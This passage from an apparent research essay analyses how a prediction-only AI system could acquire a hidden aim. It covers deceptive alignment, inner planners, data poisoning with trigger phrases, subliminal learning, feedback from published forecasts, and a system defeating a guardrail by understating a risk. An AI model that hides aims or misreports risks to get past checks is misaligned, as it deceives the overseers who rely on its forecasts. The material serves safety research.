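The experimenters should also start some runs with the aim at a tenth or a hundredth of its full strength, because an aim that formed without reward would have to pass through such a stage. If these weak versions always faded while the full-strength ones lasted, the persistence of planted behaviour would be weak evidence about whether prediction alone could produce a hidden aim.

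## How a hidden aim could arise in a system trained only to predict

In the experiments on how long planted behaviour lasts, researchers put the behaviour there. Without such tampering, a hidden aim would need another source. The predictor might pick up goals from the people it learns to model, develop planning machinery because planning helps it predict, or absorb a tendency from particular examples in its data. All of this could happen while training only reduces log loss on a fixed dataset. An aim could also come from feedback, but only if the predictor's published answers affect its later training data or which version the developers keep.

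*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) gives a detailed reply to six such arguments for the view that an advanced system trained to imitate people would cause human extinction. Cohen and Hutter also worked on the Bayesian imitator that asks for help, and Cohen co-wrote LawZero's formal safety argument. The paper begins with a simple case for safety. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would accept human extinction. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training aims for a good one.

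This argument is convincing for behaviour that would often look inhuman, but less convincing for a deviation so rare that the imitation stays excellent on average. There are no data on what people would do with total power, because nobody has had it. A system could also defeat a guardrail without doing anything inhuman, for example by understating a risk, as people often do.

### Learning to model people who have goals

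To predict what someone will write, a network has to represent what that person wants. Bengio and colleagues think that training on human writing plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives. People also lie selectively. An accountant who steals from her employer, for example, reports nearly every figure correctly, so a network that models her well has learned when a lie is useful and how to keep it consistent with everything else.

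Modelling authors could distort a language model's factual answers. An ordinary language model completing "The drug is" estimates what the author would write next. If most documents about the drug come from its manufacturer, the answer will tend to serve the manufacturer's interests, even though the network has no interest of its own in the drug.

LawZero's remedy is to mark statements as claims. Suppose the manufacturer would call the drug safe 95 percent of the time if it were safe and 90 percent of the time if it were not. A predictor that treats the manufacturer's statement as a claim should raise its probability that the drug is safe from 50 percent to only 51 percent. If an independent laboratory would call a safe drug safe 90 percent of the time and an unsafe one safe 10 percent of the time, the same statement from the laboratory should raise the probability from 50 percent to 90 percent.

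The remedy works only if the network learns to treat "the drug is safe" differently from "somebody wrote that the drug is safe". Outside formal science, nearly all the data are records of what somebody wrote. Bengio and colleagues expect the distinction to carry over because a single fact can explain many people's claims, along with measurements and their consequences. Accurate records can contain claims that contradict each other, but the facts behind them must be consistent. They call this a premise to test, not a proven result. One test would compare the predictor's answers about a fact with its answers about what people claim, using topics where the data contain mostly claims.

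Marking statements as claims does not remove the predictor's models of scheming people. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Scientist AI predictor could still reproduce ordinary next-word predictions, which means it must represent authors' aims as well as a language model does. The design is meant to keep those aims out of factual answers. That separation should be weakest where nobody observes the truth, as with a minister's real motive, because the network could repeat what people with a stake in the answer usually say without raising its measured loss.

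In a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, a model comes to treat its own recent text as the origin story of a superintelligence, and continues the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that a model has little reason to believe this unless somebody deliberately sets up the situation. They add that even then, the model would be predicting a human author, and human authors cannot write plans for taking over the world that would actually work.

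That limit may be looser for a predictor than for an imitator. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that a predictor can forecast people unlike any in its data, such as more capable people who might exist under a stated condition. The predictor would still be limited to what some conceivable human could write. Either way, a character who wanted to get a dangerous action past the guardrail would only need to report a low number, which is well within human ability.

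### Planning as a means to prediction

Some researchers argue that the best predictor in a hard enough domain would be a planner, because planning is a more general method than a long list of special rules. One chess network looks ahead to predict good moves, which is a limited example of this.

Optimisation can also appear inside a network trained on a simple prediction task. Johannes von Oswald and co-authors showed that a simplified attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in the input, can carry out a step of gradient descent. Suppose the input contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the network has to predict the partner of 3. A learner that starts with the rule "multiply by zero" and takes one gradient step of size 0.2 gets the multiplier

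w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2,

and so predicts 6. The layer gets the same answer by multiplying 3 by each earlier first number, weighting the results by the second numbers, and adding them up: 0.2 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 6. Small transformers that the researchers trained on problems of this type behaved much like this construction.

This shows that training on prediction can produce an optimiser, but the optimiser's objective is to fit the examples in its input. Its only "action" is to set an internal number, and it stops when the forward pass ends. To have a hidden aim, the network would also need a preference about the world and a way to make its answers serve that preference.

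The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky offered one account of how a hidden aim could arise, which Cohen and Hutter call the Attention Director Argument. Predicting very well may require choosing what to think about. Something inside the network would make those choices with the goal of predicting accurately. It would seek control over humanity and its resources, since that would help with most goals.

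Cohen and Hutter reply that the attention director has to model the effects of its choices, and that two models fit everything it has experienced. In the narrow model, its choices affect only the computation that leads to the current answer. In the wide model, they also change a computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the world. Both models contain the detailed knowledge of the world needed for prediction, but the wide one also needs rules for how each possible choice would alter the world. The director has never observed such an effect and does not need those rules for its task, so it should favor the narrow model, which is simpler.

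This is a good reply for an ordinary imitator, and it also explains why an internal search can be powerful without being dangerous. It is weaker for the Scientist AI predictor, which has to forecast the effects of its own published answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations in which published predictions change outcomes, then adding the results to the dataset. Training would then reward the network for learning most of what the wide model adds, except the link between the published answer and the choice the network is making now.

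In a related argument, Yudkowsky claimed in 2023 that a system that can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter accept that some such ability may exist, but point out that a planning routine needs a goal, a set of available actions and a model of their effects. If the routine plans how to manufacture computers by sending emails, it outputs the text of some emails, and nothing happens unless another part of the system sends them. The routine would become dangerous only if it received the network's own outputs as its available actions, and simulating a person does not require that.

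In their reply, the missing piece is a connection between parts the network already has. That fits the earlier estimate that an aim built on existing machinery could use very little capacity. It also suggests that researchers who find a planner inside a predictor should check what the planner's results feed into.

David Krueger, another AI researcher, suggested in 2019 that an imitator might learn "achieve this optimally" because it is a simpler rule than "achieve this as a person would". Cohen and Hutter answer that the imitator has to explain all its data, and a rule that describes human behaviour in most situations and perfect optimisation in a few is more complicated than one that describes human behaviour throughout. Apart from the one about deceptive alignment, the last of the six arguments concerns agents inside simple programs. Cohen and Hutter reply that any data such agents might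 broadcast have a simpler explanation without the agents.

A planner would also have to develop gradually. A fully competent one might lie once in 100 million questions, but an early version would probably misjudge its opportunities. If it told the same lie on one question in 10,000, it would add 0.00045 nats to the average loss, 10,000 times as much as the competent version. Training would push against the early version long before it became competent. This is a serious obstacle if the aim develops together with the skill to pursue it. It matters less if the network first learns to judge opportunities in order to predict other agents, and only later applies that judgement to its own answers.

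### Whether an inner planner would hide and survive

Cohen and Hutter consider deceptive alignment as a way a planner might survive training. They note that Hubinger and colleagues argued only that it might happen and used worked examples from reinforcement learning. To apply the idea to imitation, Cohen and Hutter imagine a network with one part that imitates humans and a planner that decides whether to pass on that part's output. The planner always passes the output on during training so that it can pursue its own goal later.

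They first object that the planner does not need the beliefs this strategy requires. It can treat its world as ending when the forward pass ends, because nothing that happens afterwards helps the network predict. It does not need to believe that it will persist through the next update, or to identify itself with any part of the world. Current planning algorithms work without such beliefs about themselves.

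A predictor doesn't need beliefs about its own training and deployment, which makes deceptive alignment less natural than it can sound, but it could still have them. A predictor with broad knowledge will know about training and deployment anyway. A planner that used this knowledge and one that ignored it could give identical answers throughout training, in which case the loss would not distinguish them. The objection therefore depends on how much extra description the beliefs require, which may be less for the Scientist AI predictor than for an imitator.

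The second objection is that training would gradually degrade the planner. During training, the planner only approves the imitator's output, so a constant "yes" would give the same answers, and the planner's parameters would be more useful for something else, such as spotting exceptions. Because the planner has only one acceptable choice, it also cannot steer its own gradient. If the planner and the imitator share parameters, Cohen and Hutter expect the planner's function to degrade, much as a network trained on pictures and sounds would lose its ability to process sounds if training continued on pictures alone.

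Like the evidence on circuit efficiency, this objection is strong against a planner that works on every question but weaker against a selective deviator that adds only a small mechanism for its exceptions. Cohen and Hutter say that their argument is not decisive, and that networks which reuse the same weights in several places complicate it.

### Examples that carry a tendency

An attacker can use ordinary training data to plant a behaviour. Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant across this range, so the share of the data an attacker has to control shrinks as the dataset grows. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

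Data poisoning can plant a hidden behaviour without reinforcement learning. If poisoned documents contain a trigger followed by strange text, a language model predicts those documents better by producing strange text after the trigger. In the Scientist AI design, the same documents would show only that somebody wrote strange text after the trigger. An attacker would have to get false statements recorded as facts, or plant claims that distort the posterior. Bengio and colleagues think such manipulation would be difficult, but they exclude it from their analysis.

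Training data could also shape a model without an attacker. The internet contains much writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model that learns to expect this behaviour from an AI might produce it when asked to act as one. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One learned from ordinary data and another from data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary data plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one version and behaving well for the other.

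The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of which would serve a misaligned system's goals. They wrote the synthetic documents to match the questions drawn from articles, and held out the questions drawn from textbooks to test whether the effect would generalize.

| Training data | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
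|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which extended to the textbook questions and persisted through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. After that training, and with an added instruction to behave well, the model that had seen good examples made bad choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary data. Adding good examples only in the last 1 percent of training worked nearly as well as including them throughout.

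The evidence that stories about bad AI make models behave badly is weaker. A model that chose at random would score 50 percent, so the scores of 45 and 51 percent could partly reflect models with little preference either way. The bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions, and after the later training, the model trained on those examples made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues were also able to do only one training run of each kind. The fall to 31 percent when they removed discussion of AI is better evidence that ordinary text has some influence.

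These experiments measure how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave, not whether the model has a hidden aim. The questions described the choice openly, so the models did not have to work out that a factual answer could serve some purpose. In the Scientist AI design, a question about harm is about what will happen, not what an AI would say. The results matter more for that design if its factual answers drift toward those a character would give.

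One possible explanation for emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning on bad examples raises the probability the model assigns to their author being malicious. Suppose that probability starts at one in 1,000, and a malicious author is 20 times as likely as a careful one to write each piece of insecure code. After three such pieces, the odds are about eight to one that the author is malicious, so a model that continues the author's text should predict malice on other subjects too. Tice and colleagues found that their good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment.

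If this explanation is right, the spread of bad behaviour comes from the same kind of inference that makes a language model good at prediction. A predictor that kept claims separate from facts could infer that an author was malicious and still answer factual questions honestly.

Aims could also spread through data that seem to have nothing to do with them. In subliminal learning, which researchers reported in 2025, a model with some trait writes data such as lists of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those lists picks up the trait. The effect depends on the two models having closely related starting weights. Let δ be the small difference between the writer's weights and the learner's, and let J be the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in output on the lists. The writer's outputs then differ from the learner's by about Jδ. A gradient step of size η that reduces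 the squared difference changes the learner's weights by ηJᵀJδ, and

δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²,

which is never negative. Any data on which the two models differ therefore pull the learner's weights toward the writer's, whatever the data are about. The calculation does not guarantee that a particular trait will come across, since the step may change other things instead.

A hidden aim in one predictor could reach its successor in this way if both started from the same weights and the successor was trained on the first one's answers. Starting each new predictor from fresh random weights should remove most of this effect. LawZero's early experiments lack this protection because they use fine-tuned language models.

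### Feedback from published predictions

A predictor can improve its score by predicting better or by making the world easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when training produces a system that uses the second method. A news recommender, for example, could raise its accuracy by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden if the learner does not respond to it.

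In the simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the honest prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. With squared error, this false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the current loss and removes the other number's variance from the next step's loss. If that variance is well above 0.25, a learner that tries to reduce future loss should give the false prediction every time.

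Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never gave the false prediction. Each update reduced the error on the current numbers, regardless of how the current prediction affected later numbers. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, learners often gave the false prediction, even though the loss function was the same. The selection step favoured learners whose past predictions had made their present task easier.

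The same happened in a simulated news service, where selecting the most accurate recommenders made accuracy rise faster but also made readers' interests and the mix of readers shift faster. For a given level of accuracy, selection caused extra shift only among recommenders more than 60 percent accurate, which suggests that weak predictors may not reveal the problem. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that one learner's manipulation would benefit another. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

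These results are good evidence that selection on outcomes can train a predictor to influence the world, although the researchers built the opportunity into each environment. They also support LawZero's decision to forbid choosing among saved versions by how their forecasts turned out. Choosing the best of 20 versions can make a pattern at most 20 times as common. But if developers repeat the choice seven times, each time training 20 new versions from the last winner, the limit rises to 20⁷, or about 1.3 billion. If selection happened to favour a dangerous pattern, it could then make that pattern common even if it started at one in a billion.

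Consequence-invariant training rules this out within a run, but developers could accidentally reintroduce it by abandoning designs whose deployed forecasts scored badly and copying those that scored well. This would be a slower version of the same selection. To avoid it, they would have to compare designs on records that none of the designs could have influenced.

Retraining on new records is less worrying by itself. Suppose a published forecast of a bank failure causes the bank to fail. A later predictor that learns from the record should learn that such forecasts cause failures, but it gets no credit for having caused one. The Scientist AI design also has to deal with forecasts that make themselves true, since several different ones could be accurate, as in the marker example. Bengio and colleagues require any published probability q to satisfy

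q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)),

which means that the predictor Q would still give q for statement y in context x if the system published q. When several values qualify, the scaffold chooses among them by written rules that people can inspect. This takes the choice away from the network, provided that the network reports all the candidates honestly.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning makes it much easier to explain why a system would acquire an aim, because it rewards answers for their effects. Even when it is set to ignore future rewards, it can produce an agent that acts as if they mattered. Krueger and colleagues tested a standard method called Q-learning with this setting, in a game where giving up some reward now led to more at the next step. The agent should have taken the immediate reward, but in three of five runs it gave up that reward 80 to 90 percent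 of the time. Its current and previous actions tended to match, so the method credited the current action with a benefit that the previous one had caused.

Developers often start reinforcement learning from a pure predictor and penalise the system for moving too far from it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent when the starting point is a Bayesian predictor of trusted behaviour. One reason may be that the penalty for a selective deviation is small when averaged over a long episode. If the predictor gives some course of action a one-in-a-million chance, an agent that always takes it, and otherwise follows the predictor, incurs a total penalty of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, which is about 0.0014 nats per word over a 10,000-word episode.
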